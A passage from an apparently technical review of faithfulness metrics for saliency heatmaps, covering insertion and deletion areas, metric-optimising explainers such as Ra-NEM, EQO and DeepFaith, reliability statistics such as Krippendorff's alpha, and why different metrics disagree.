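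The order of the scores also doesn't reveal whether a part counts for or against the class. Subtracting 0.5 from every score in a heatmap turns its low-scored parts into evidence against the class and leaves every area unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the sign directly. They take the part $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence:

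$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*)$$

Confidence should fall if the score $w(x^*)$ is positive and rise if it is negative. The heatmap fails the test when $w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets covering text classification, question answering and questions about images. Most methods did poorly on it, and raw attention did worst. Attention weights are never negative, so a raw attention map presents every highlighted part as support for the answer. In many of the image questions, removing the regions with the most attention made the model more confident. Multiplying the attention by its gradient greatly reduced the violations. But the test examines only one part of each input, so a heatmap can pass even if its signs are wrong everywhere else.

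### Step size, range and model

The number of parts removed at each step affects how sensitive the area is to their order. In the four-region model, removing one region at a time gives the correct order ABCD an area of 0.325 and BACD an area of 0.350. Removing two regions at a time gives both orders an area of 0.35, because A and B are removed together.

Stopping early can reverse a ranking. In the earlier model, region A alone gives 0.6, B and C together give 0.9, and B or C alone gives 0.1. Deleting the regions in the order BCA lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 at the first step, while the order ABC has no effect until the second step. BCA therefore has the lower, and so better, area over the first third of the curve, 0.25 against 0.30, but ABC has the lower area over the whole curve, 0.50 against 0.57.

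In a milder case from the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the full range with attention masking, but Rollout led slightly over the first 30%, by 0.110 to 0.117. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the curves can therefore sometimes choose which method wins. Stopping early keeps the images close to the original, but it leaves most of the heatmap's ranking untested.

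Areas also aren't comparable between models. Suppose a second model has the same four regions, each contributing half as much, and a base score of 0.5, so that the intact image still scores 0.9. The correct order gets an AOPC of 0.27 on this model, while the order CADB, which is worse than a random guess, got 0.38 on the first. A reader comparing the two numbers would wrongly conclude that the second model had the less faithful heatmap.

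The remedy is to rescale each result between the lowest and highest values that any order could get for that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Edin and colleagues (2024) call this Normalized AOPC. On the first model the limits are 0.26 and 0.54, so CADB gets 0.43, and the correct order on the second model gets 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order, which is possible for four regions but not for the 196 patches of an ordinary vision transformer. For larger inputs, a search can find approximate limits. Rescaling doesn't change how methods rank on a single input, but it can change how they rank on average, because it gives more weight to inputs on which all orders have similar areas.

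### When one of two regions is enough

For the cat photograph, a heatmap that ranked the ear first and the tail last had an area of 0.80 on both the insertion and deletion tests. That is the best possible score for insertion but the worst possible for deletion. A random order averages 0.67 on either test, so this heatmap does worse than the average random order on deletion.

Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) consider that verdict unfair in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, because the heatmap correctly marks one of several valid explanations. But the verdict is reasonable if the purpose is to list everything the network could fall back on. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier would give the same answer without a particular region needs to know about the tail.

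They also report that both tests barely penalise a heatmap for marking too much. On an image of a handwritten digit, they compared a focused mask with one that also covered features the network clearly didn't use, and the two had nearly identical insertion and deletion scores. This is a single image from an artificial dataset, but the result follows from how the area is calculated. Colouring an irrelevant region more strongly changes the area only if the region moves ahead of another in the order of insertion or deletion.

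Their alternative, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), subtracts the share of the image that scores above a threshold:

$$\mathrm{MSI} = \text{base score} - \text{share of pixels marked}$$

The base score combines the network's accuracy when it is given only the marked pixels, its accuracy when it is given only the others, and shortened insertion and deletion curves. Subtracting the heatmap's size has the same weakness as the Complexity term in ADCC, since a faithful heatmap sometimes has to be large. Singh and colleagues also recommend setting the threshold to the value that gives the highest MSI, so the metric is partly tuned to the heatmaps it evaluates.

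They trained an explanation method, LAX, towards the same goals and found that it had the best MSI. On photographs of birds, LAX scored 0.18 and Grad-CAM scored −0.02, although both marked about 26% of the image. Grad-CAM did better on the ordinary deletion test, which removes a fixed share of pixels at each step. It scored 0.284 against 0.317 for LAX, where lower is better.

### Training a network to get the best area

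Anyone who treats the area as a measure of faithfulness has reason to optimise it directly, as Møller and colleagues do with Ra-NEM. Their method attaches a second network to the classifier. The classifier stays fixed, and the second network reads its internal activations and gives every pixel a score. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for a training image.
2. Draw six random numbers of pixels, spread over the range from one pixel to the whole image.
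3. For each number $k$, keep the $k$ highest-scored pixels and replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise.
4. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives the original class a higher probability on these images.

Each value of $k$ corresponds to one point on the insertion curve, so the average probability over random values of $k$ estimates the area under the curve. Selecting the top $k$ pixels is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before ranking them and uses a smooth approximation of the selection to compute gradients.

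Møller and colleagues accept that real networks may not satisfy their condition that each best set of pixels contains the previous one. They reply that every method that presents a single heatmap makes the same assumption. Without it, a method would have to show a separate map for each number of pixels.

Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 1,000 others. The measure was the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

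| Network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| Vision transformer | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt is an earlier method by the same group. Ra-NEM had the best average, 0.494 against 0.422 for RISE, and it produced a heatmap in about 4 milliseconds, compared with almost 13 seconds for RISE. On ResNet50 and the vision transformer, however, its lead over the second-placed method didn't reach the significance level that the other comparisons did, and four methods beat it on VGG16.

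The result on VGG16 is surprising because Ra-NEM is trained to optimise the metric. Møller and colleagues explain that Ra-NEM predicts a heatmap from what it learned on other images, while methods such as RISE run many altered versions of the image itself through the classifier. Ra-NEM's prediction can therefore be wrong for an unfamiliar image. Its results show that training on the area is feasible, but not what the best possible area is.

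They also report that zeroing 16.8% of the input in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet50's predicted class, against 24.2% for RISE. This is another removal test with a fill that Ra-NEM had trained on, so Ra-NEM probably had some advantage. In a separate check, they scrambled the classifier's weights, and the new heatmaps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.05 on average). A heatmap that ignored the classifier would have failed this check, but Ra-NEM reads the classifier's activations, so scrambling the weights would disrupt its heatmaps whether or not they had been faithful.

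### High scores through a different computation

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) examined heatmaps from a much more direct optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which works on one image at a time. EQO first searches for a mask that keeps about 10% of the image and gives the class the highest possible score. It then extends the mask to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with 100 optimisation steps at each size, and averages the five masks into a heatmap.

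On ImageNet, EQO reached an insertion area of 0.729 for VGG16 and 0.849 for ResNet50. The best of eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. EQO's heatmaps consisted of scattered fragments, although they would be by far the most faithful in the comparison if the area measured faithfulness.

To find out how the network recognised the object in the partly restored images, Zhang and McMillan switched off some of its internal channels. For each original image, they went to the last block of feature channels and turned off the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most. They repeated this until the probability had halved. With the same channels off, they ran the insertion test again and computed

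$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with the channels off}}{\text{insertion area with all channels on}}$$

A low $\rho$ means the insertion score depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. For the eleven existing methods, $\rho$ was between 0.335 and 0.457 on the two networks. For EQO it was 0.793 and 0.822, so its heatmaps kept about four fifths of their score without those channels. Turning off the same number of random channels hardly changed the score of any method, with $\rho$ close to 1.

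A second test ran EQO on a completely black image, targeting in turn each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network didn't already predict for that image. VGG16 ended up predicting the target class in 94.7% of trials, and ResNet50 in 97.1%. This is possible because the fill differs in colour from the image, so a mask that mixes the two can create patterns of its own. Similarly, a network retrained for ROAR can infer the class from the shape of the holes, but the network in this test was not retrained.

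Zhang and McMillan call this effect pathway rerouting. They then constrained the optimiser with a filter, ClipGrad, which cancels updates that would push internal activations away from their values on the intact image. Its strictest variant is VM (Value Matching). AVM is a one-sided version of VM, and IBM (Inactivated Binary Matching) only stops the optimiser from activating units that were inactive on the intact image. The table gives the results for VGG16.

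| Heatmap | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | $\rho$ (lower is better) | Requested class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | – |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | – |
| EQO with VM | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| EQO with IBM | 0.566 | 0.081 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| EQO with AVM | 0.557 | 0.080 | 0.424 | 95.2% |
| EQO alone | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 94.7% |

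EQO has the worst deletion area in the table, so reporting both tests gives some warning, but subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area hides it. On ImageNet, the difference still puts unrestrained EQO first, at 0.544 on VGG16 and 0.642 on ResNet50, compared with 0.386 and 0.424 for the best existing methods. Møller and colleagues combine the two areas this way, although they use a blurred image for insertion.

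The restrained versions give some support to optimisation. With VM, the heatmaps depend on the original channels about as much as RISE's do, yet their insertion area is higher than that of any existing method in the comparison. So EQO's gain came partly from finding better regions and partly from rerouting.

The two checks don't always agree. AVM has an ordinary $\rho$ but does slightly worse than EQO alone on the black-image test. On a vision transformer, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, the ratio was 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for AttnLRP, which doesn't optimise the insertion area. On this model, only the black-image test and the comparison of internal activations clearly exposed the problem.

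A heatmap with a good area may correctly describe how the network responds to the altered images, but people consult a heatmap to learn why the network gave its answer for the original image. Suppose the COVID-19 network had relied on the side marker, and an optimiser found scattered patches of tissue that also triggered "COVID-19" on a blank background. A heatmap of those patches could get an excellent insertion area even though it left out the marker.

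Zhang and McMillan didn't test Ra-NEM, so these results don't show whether it has the same fault. It has fewer opportunities to exploit a single image, because it must predict heatmaps for images it hasn't trained on. It also uses three fills, and its masks either keep or replace each pixel, whereas EQO can blend a pixel with its replacement. But Ra-NEM's training rewards any mask that keeps the class probability high, whether or not the mask reflects the original computation.

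### Training and testing on the same ten metrics

Using many metrics may guard against exploiting a single one. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce heatmaps that do well on ten faithfulness metrics at once. Six of the metrics, including deletion and insertion, use only the order of the heatmap's scores. The other four correlate the scores with changes in the output of the model being explained.

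DeepFaith first collects heatmaps from up to 14 existing methods for each input and removes near-duplicates. It scores the rest on all ten metrics and keeps only those that reach a set standard on every one. Early in training, it mainly imitates the selected heatmaps. Later, it mainly learns to make the total score of a set of parts of the input correlate with the effect of removing that set.

Guo and colleagues then ranked DeepFaith against existing methods on the same ten metrics, using inputs held out from training. The 12 tasks covered images, text and tabular data. DeepFaith had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for the best on the other two, both involving the classification of news articles. On the image tasks, its average rank was between 2.9 and 4.4 among 15 methods, so other methods ranked first on many of the individual metrics.

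DeepFaith's results on held-out inputs show that it did more than memorize its training examples. But because its training material was selected using the ten metrics, the results don't show that it is more faithful in any other sense. Once trained, DeepFaith produces heatmaps without access to the model it explains, so if that model changed, the heatmaps would stay the same until someone retrained DeepFaith.

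Guo and colleagues support the approach with a theorem that one ideal set of scores would be optimal on all ten metrics. The proof assumes that such scores exist, and in particular that removing a set of parts with a higher total score has at least as large an effect as removing a set with a lower one.

The model with regions A, B and C shows that this can be impossible. Removing C alone lowers the output by 0.3 and removing A alone doesn't lower it at all, so C needs a higher score than A. But removing A and B lowers it by 0.8, and removing C and B lowers it by only 0.3, so A needs a higher score than C. No heatmap can satisfy both conditions. When parts of the input interact like this, a network trained on all ten metrics has to learn a compromise, and the theorem doesn't establish how faithful that compromise is.

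### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Supporters of optimisation would have to show that their gains hold on tests not used in training. For DeepFaith, that means leaving some of the ten metrics out of both the filtering and the training, and ranking the methods on the omitted metrics alone. For Ra-NEM, it means using a fill that was not used in its training, such as ROAD's, and repeating the insertion test with the supporting channels off. If Ra-NEM's $\rho$ were close to RISE's, the main reason to doubt it would be much weaker.

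Networks whose decision rule is known would provide a more direct test. If a network can only solve its task by using certain parts of the input, a heatmap with a better area should give those parts higher scores. An optimised heatmap that improved its area but gave those parts lower scores would be a clear counterexample.

Critics would have to show that rerouting affects methods that people use. EQO without a filter is a diagnostic tool, and none of the eleven existing methods had a $\rho$ close to EQO's. The experiments show that a large area can be misleading, but they don't overturn the published rankings of ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan also acknowledge that less conspicuous fills, such as ROAD's, may limit the effect, and that $\rho$ has no threshold above which a heatmap counts as unfaithful. Testing $\rho$ on networks whose computation is already known would show whether it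 identifies the right heatmaps.

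## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Researchers usually have no correct heatmap for comparison, so they can't directly check whether a metric is accurate. They can still check whether its results are consistent, but sceptics argue that the common metrics fail even this weaker test. If a metric ranks explanation methods differently from one image to the next, or its results conflict with those of other metrics of the same property, its ranking gives little reason to choose the top-ranked method.

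### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) takes its tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. Psychologists can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly, so they examine whether a questionnaire gives consistent results (its reliability) separately from whether it measures the intended trait (its validity). Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. For instance, Average Drop would rank a map of ones first or joint first on every image, but this consistency wouldn't make the ranking valid.

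Tomsett and colleagues used one convolutional network, which classified 86% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared four explanation methods: sensitivity maps, DeepSHAP, gradient × input (the derivative multiplied by the pixel's value) and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network. As a control, they added an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

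They scored the heatmaps with the AOPC under positive and negative perturbation, removing up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. They also used a single-pixel correlation, which compares each pixel's score with the drop in confidence when only that pixel changes. They estimated it from 100 random pixels to save computation. They ran every test with two fills, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

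Gradient × input won the positive test when the fill was the average colour, and DeepSHAP won when the fill was random colours. The negative test ranked the methods in the same order with both fills, but that order was roughly the reverse of the positive one. The top two were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which ignores the network. DeepSHAP came third and gradient × input came last.

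Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large patches of even colour, and filling these with the average colour removes little information that the network uses. Second, DeepSHAP and gradient × input can mark pixels as evidence against the class. Removing those pixels first should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images it was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat a random order.

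The two tests can also disagree about a heatmap without either being wrong, because each removes only 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. The positive test therefore examines only the top tenth of each ranking, and the negative test only the bottom tenth.

### Krippendorff's alpha and rank correlation

To measure how consistently a metric ranks the methods, Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge who puts the methods in order. Krippendorff's alpha compares the judges' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

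$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the expected one. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images as follows:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
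| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If disagreement is the squared difference between two ranks, the average disagreement is 1.11 between ranks of the same method on different images and 1.5 between any two of the nine ranks in the table. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.11/1.5 = 0.26, even though A ranks first on two of the three images and C ranks last on two.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings directly. For $n$ items without ties,

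$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Images 1 and 2 agree on A and swap B and C, so their correlation is 0.5. With thousands of images and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images.

The table gives alpha for the longest version of each perturbation test, with 100 pixels removed, and for the single-pixel correlation.

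| Metric | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, positive | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, negative | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value here is 0.48. Even that value is partly due to the edge detector, which did consistently badly on the positive test. Without the edge detector, alpha falls to 0.37.

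The threshold of 0.65 is demanding, though. With only two methods and many images, alpha equals $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of images on which the better method wins. If it wins on 70% of them, alpha is only 0.16, and reaching 0.65 would take wins on about 90%. Someone who needs one method for general use would still be sensible to choose the one that wins on 70%.

A low alpha therefore shows that the average ranking is a poor guide to which method will do best on the next image. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) want a high alpha for this reason when they apply the same test to their own metrics in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*. A low alpha doesn't show that the average ranking arose by chance. The confidence intervals for the average AOPC scores were very narrow, so another 10,000 images of the same kind would probably give nearly the same averages. Alpha also can't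 separate errors in the metric from real differences between images. If DeepSHAP is more faithful on some images and gradient × input on others, an accurate metric would have a low alpha too.

### Correlations between metrics

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different metrics agree about the heatmaps from a single method. They computed Spearman's correlation between two metrics' scores over the 10,000 images. The coefficient for the single-pixel correlation and the positive AOPC ranged from 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for sensitivity maps. Even the two versions of the positive AOPC, which used different fills, correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77.

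The correlations between positive and negative AOPC ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, with the highest for DeepSHAP. A high AOPC is good in the positive test and bad in the negative one. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention, a positive correlation therefore means that the tests disagree, and DeepSHAP's maps tended to do well on one test for the same images on which they did badly on the other. The slightly negative correlations between the single-pixel measure and the negative AOPC, which they present as a conflict, would then be weak agreement.

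A likely explanation is that the network's confidence drops easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. Frog pictures fit this pattern, since their heatmaps generally scored better than those of other classes on the positive test and worse on the negative one. Correlations over images therefore partly reflect differences between the images and don't directly show whether two metrics would rank the methods in the same order.

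The experiment covers one network and one dataset of tiny images. Tomsett and colleagues say that it illustrates how metrics *can* be unreliable, and they recommend repeating the checks on each new model and dataset. The change of winner and the success of the edge detector are harder to dismiss than the alpha values, because both appear in averages over all the images.

### When random maps score better than real ones

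In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested heatmaps for networks that classify videos. They compared insertion and deletion, each with square patches and with superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar pixels. On average, random maps scored better than Grad-CAM on deletion. In one example, deleting the top 20% of the random map left the video more recognisable than deleting the top 20% of Grad-CAM's map, but it lowered the network's confidence more. Li and colleagues conclude that scattered holes can act as an adversarial input, which misleads a network without removing much evidence.

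They proposed a measure of a metric's reliability based on two assumptions. One is that a heatmap made by a reasonable method is more faithful than a random map. The other is that the ranking of methods stays the same from video to video. For each video $p$, let $w_p$ be the share of methods that score better than a random map, and let $A_p$ be the list of all the methods' scores. The measure is

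$$\alpha_{\text{video}} = \frac{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q\,\rho(A_p, A_q)}{\sum_{p<q} w_p w_q}$$

This measure averages the Spearman correlations between videos, giving more weight to videos on which real methods beat the random map. With equal weights, it would be nearly the same as Krippendorff's alpha.

With five explanation methods, insertion was much more reliable than deletion by this measure. Superpixels improved deletion slightly and barely changed insertion. Li and colleagues then used only insertion to evaluate the methods. On one network and dataset, the area under the insertion curve was 0.21 for the random map, 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.80 for their own method, STEP.

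The formula only weakly enforces its first assumption. If a random map beats four of the five methods on every video, all the weights are 0.2 and cancel out, so the metric can still score a perfect 1. The assumption is also questionable, since Samek and colleagues had found sensitivity maps that did worse than a random order on SUN397. A metric that correctly ranked such maps below random would get a lower weight.

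The other assumption favours any metric with a consistent bias. Li and colleagues observe that smooth, continuous maps tend to score better on insertion. This bias would make rankings more consistent across videos whether or not smooth maps are more faithful, and STEP's training objective explicitly rewards smoothness. Li and colleagues also prefer insertion, while *Making Sense of Dependence* advises the opposite.

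### Comparisons of many metrics

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) covered more metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They applied 14, six of them measures of faithfulness, to nine explanation methods and three dummy maps: a random one, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with one.

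They averaged each method's scores and compared the metrics with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Without ties, tau is the share of method pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of the pairs.

When pixels were replaced with black, no two faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset. Faithfulness Correlation compares the total score of a set of pixels with the effect of replacing the set, and Faithfulness Estimate does the same with the scores of individual features. On ImageNet, these two metrics had a tau of 0.82 with ResNet-50 and 0.73 with VGG-16, but their correlation wasn't significant on CIFAR-10. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity are deletion tests that remove pixels and patches, respectively. They had a tau of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 but no significant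 correlation on ImageNet.

The metrics may still be related. Each tau compares only about a dozen methods, and Stassin and colleagues corrected for the large number of comparisons, so a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance. Two metrics had a tau between 0.88 and 1, but they were almost bound to agree because they measure the average and the maximum of the same quantity, which is how much a heatmap changes under small changes to the input.

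Changing the fill had little effect on Selectivity's rankings, which always had a tau above 0.85 with one another, but a large effect on Pixel Flipping's, for which some values were below 0.2. The choice of fill also changed the relation between metrics. Pixel Flipping and Monotonicity Arya, a metric that adds features in order of importance and checks whether confidence keeps rising, had a tau of −0.67 with white but almost no correlation (−0.01) with values drawn at random from the image's range. The −0.67 could mean agreement or disagreement, since a low area is good for Pixel Flipping and Stassin and colleagues don't say whether they reversed its scale. Selectivity's stability fits the breast MRI study, in which removing whole patches left the ranking mostly intact.

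No faithfulness metric ranked all three dummy maps low on every network and dataset. Pixel Flipping and Selectivity both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, which is a clear warning about these two metrics. The results for the other two dummies, a central blob and an outline, are weaker evidence against the metrics because those maps may well mark pixels that the network uses.

*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) found that no method was best on every metric, although Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. The metrics covered faithfulness, localisation and stability, so some disagreement is unsurprising. Shanklin and colleagues cite *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that an explanation can count as faithful on one metric and unfaithful on another.

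### Tests of the metrics themselves

Disagreement raises the question of which metric to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes to answer it with a metric's diagnosticity, the probability that the metric puts two explanations in the right order:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. A metric that ordered pairs at random would score 0.5. Pairs whose true order is known are hard to find, and according to Shanklin and colleagues, the study compares explanations with random ones. This comparison has the same weakness as the video measure. It is also an easy test, because a metric that separates Grad-CAM from noise may not separate Grad-CAM from Grad-CAM++.

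Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, address the same question with MetaQuantus, a framework for identifying reliable metrics. Samek, who helped introduce the AOPC, also worked on it. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) makes a larger comparison with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 explanation methods that also covers three-dimensional data. A larger benchmark can show how often and under which conditions metrics disagree, but determining which metric is right still requires an independent standard.

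The settings of a single metric can also decide the outcome of an evaluation. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) presents two procedures for exploiting this. One searches for settings that improve the score of a chosen method, and the other for settings that change the result of a comparison between methods. Both worked for faithfulness metrics on many image datasets. There is no correct heatmap to check against, so a reader can't easily tell whether someone chose the settings to manipulate the result. The paper proposes a ranking-based procedure to make evaluations more reliable and calls for researchers to be more transparent about how they conduct them.

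### A recent test in genomics

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested heatmaps for models that predict where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA. They used five explanation methods, three models and five transcription factors. In their automated survey of 3,575 papers on explaining models in genomics, 86% used only one explanation method.

The heatmaps themselves differed widely. The average Spearman correlation between two methods' scores was at most 0.373, and for one pair it was −0.021. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scored positions using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared positions divided by the number in either set. The highest average was 0.494, which means that those two methods shared about 13 of their 20 positions, or roughly two thirds. The paper's conclusion that even the closest methods agree on fewer than half of the most important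 positions therefore understates the agreement.

Zhou and colleagues measured faithfulness with deletion and insertion tests that replaced letters of the DNA sequence with a neutral symbol. On one of the models, Integrated Gradients generally had the best areas under the curve, and the insertion results mostly matched the deletion results. However, for two of the transcription factors, SP1 and TBP, every method had a deletion area close to 1. They conclude that no method consistently excels.

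Unlike in Tomsett and colleagues' study, the two tests broadly agreed, and the results varied mainly between tasks. One possible explanation for the areas near 1 is that SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, so evidence for it may be spread along the whole sequence. The model could then keep its prediction until very little of the sequence was left, and even the best possible order of removal might give a poor area.

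### Noisy measures or different questions

The metrics may disagree because they are noisy measures of a single property. Tomsett and colleagues' approach starts from this idea. If so, the metrics' scores should agree apart from error, and researchers should look for the metrics with the least error. The fall in alpha when they filled pixels with random colours may be an example of such error, as Tomsett and colleagues suggest.

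Noise can't explain every case, though. Consider the earlier model with regions A, B and C, which outputs 0.9 for the full image. Region A alone gives 0.6, B or C alone gives 0.1, and removing C from the full image lowers the output to 0.6. Suppose one explanation selects only A and another selects only C:

| Selected region | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
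|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A scores better on sufficiency, and C scores better on comprehensiveness. Both results are exact, and the two metrics measure different things, so measuring them better would not remove the conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics $F$ and $F'$ rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model score and one input, there are two explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that $F$ gives $e$ the better score and $F'$ gives $e'$ the better score. Ties don't count. One example is enough, so two metrics that almost always agree can still be rank-non-equivalent. Rank-non-equivalence therefore means that the choice of metric can matter, but experiments such as Stassin and colleagues' are needed to show how often it does.

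Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but make it precise in different ways, or agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect procedures. Shanklin and colleagues think the differences between existing metrics mostly come from the second source. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a high score in a heatmap could mean that a region is necessary for the model's output, that it is sufficient, or that changing it will change the output by a certain amount.

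### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues write a metric as a combination of three choices:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\big[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\big]$$

The **comparisons**, $\nu_{x,e}$, determine which altered inputs to compare with the original input $x$. The **assessment**, $\ell_{x,e}$, determines which response of the model's score $s$ counts in favour of the explanation $e$. The **aggregation**, $\mathcal{A}$, combines the results of all the comparisons $\omega$ into one number. They rewrite eight metrics in this form, including these six:

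| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected parts | The score should fall | One comparison |
| AOPC | Remove larger and larger sets of top-ranked parts | The score should fall | Average |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected parts | The score should stay high | One comparison |
| Insertion area | Restore larger and larger sets of top-ranked parts | The score should be high | Average |
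| Faithfulness Correlation | Replace random sets of a fixed size | Sets with a higher total score should cause larger drops | Pearson correlation |
| Infidelity | Apply random changes to the input | The heatmap should predict the size of each change in the score | Average squared error |

The table helps show why some disagreements are predictable. Comprehensiveness and the AOPC both increase as the model's score falls, but they differ in how many parts they remove. The AOPC removes parts while the insertion area adds them, so the two can easily disagree when a model has redundant evidence.

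The framework covers only metrics that judge a fixed model by its scores on the original and altered inputs. It therefore excludes both ROAR, which retrains the model, and tests of the model's internal computation, such as switching off channels. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a rival idea of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Their conclusion that the metrics share one idea therefore depends partly on which metrics they included, and the dispute over rerouted heatmaps may be a disagreement about what faithfulness is.

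### Justifying a metric by its use

If metrics measure different things, a researcher has to choose one based on what the heatmap is for. In the COVID-19 example, a hospital that wants to know whether a side marker alone can make the network report the disease needs a measure of sufficiency. If it wants to know whether covering the markers would change the network's output, it needs a measure of comprehensiveness.

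Shanklin and colleagues discuss an example from American credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a Shapley-based method. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

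The notice is meant to explain why an application failed, which helps to justify the choice of reference. The official guidance gives the example of comparing the applicant with others at or slightly above the passing score, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

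The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

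Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in every case. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, as in the ear-and-tail problem. The purpose of a notice therefore narrows the choice of metric but doesn't fully determine it.

Attributing disagreement between metrics to differences in what they measure is also risky, because almost any failure of a metric could be excused that way. For instance, one could say that Tomsett and colleagues' tests with the two fills measure sensitivity to different replacements, but few people who look at a heatmap care about either kind of sensitivity. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of what is being measured or part of how it is measured, and say that this may depend on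 the setting.

When two versions of a metric disagree, it is reasonable to check whether the intended use gives any reason to prefer one. A lender has a reason to choose between two reference applicants, so a difference between the results is informative. If the use gives no reason to prefer one fill to another, a change of winner is best treated as measurement error. Combining metrics by voting may reduce errors, but it can't determine which question to ask.

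## Whether a vote is more reliable than its metrics

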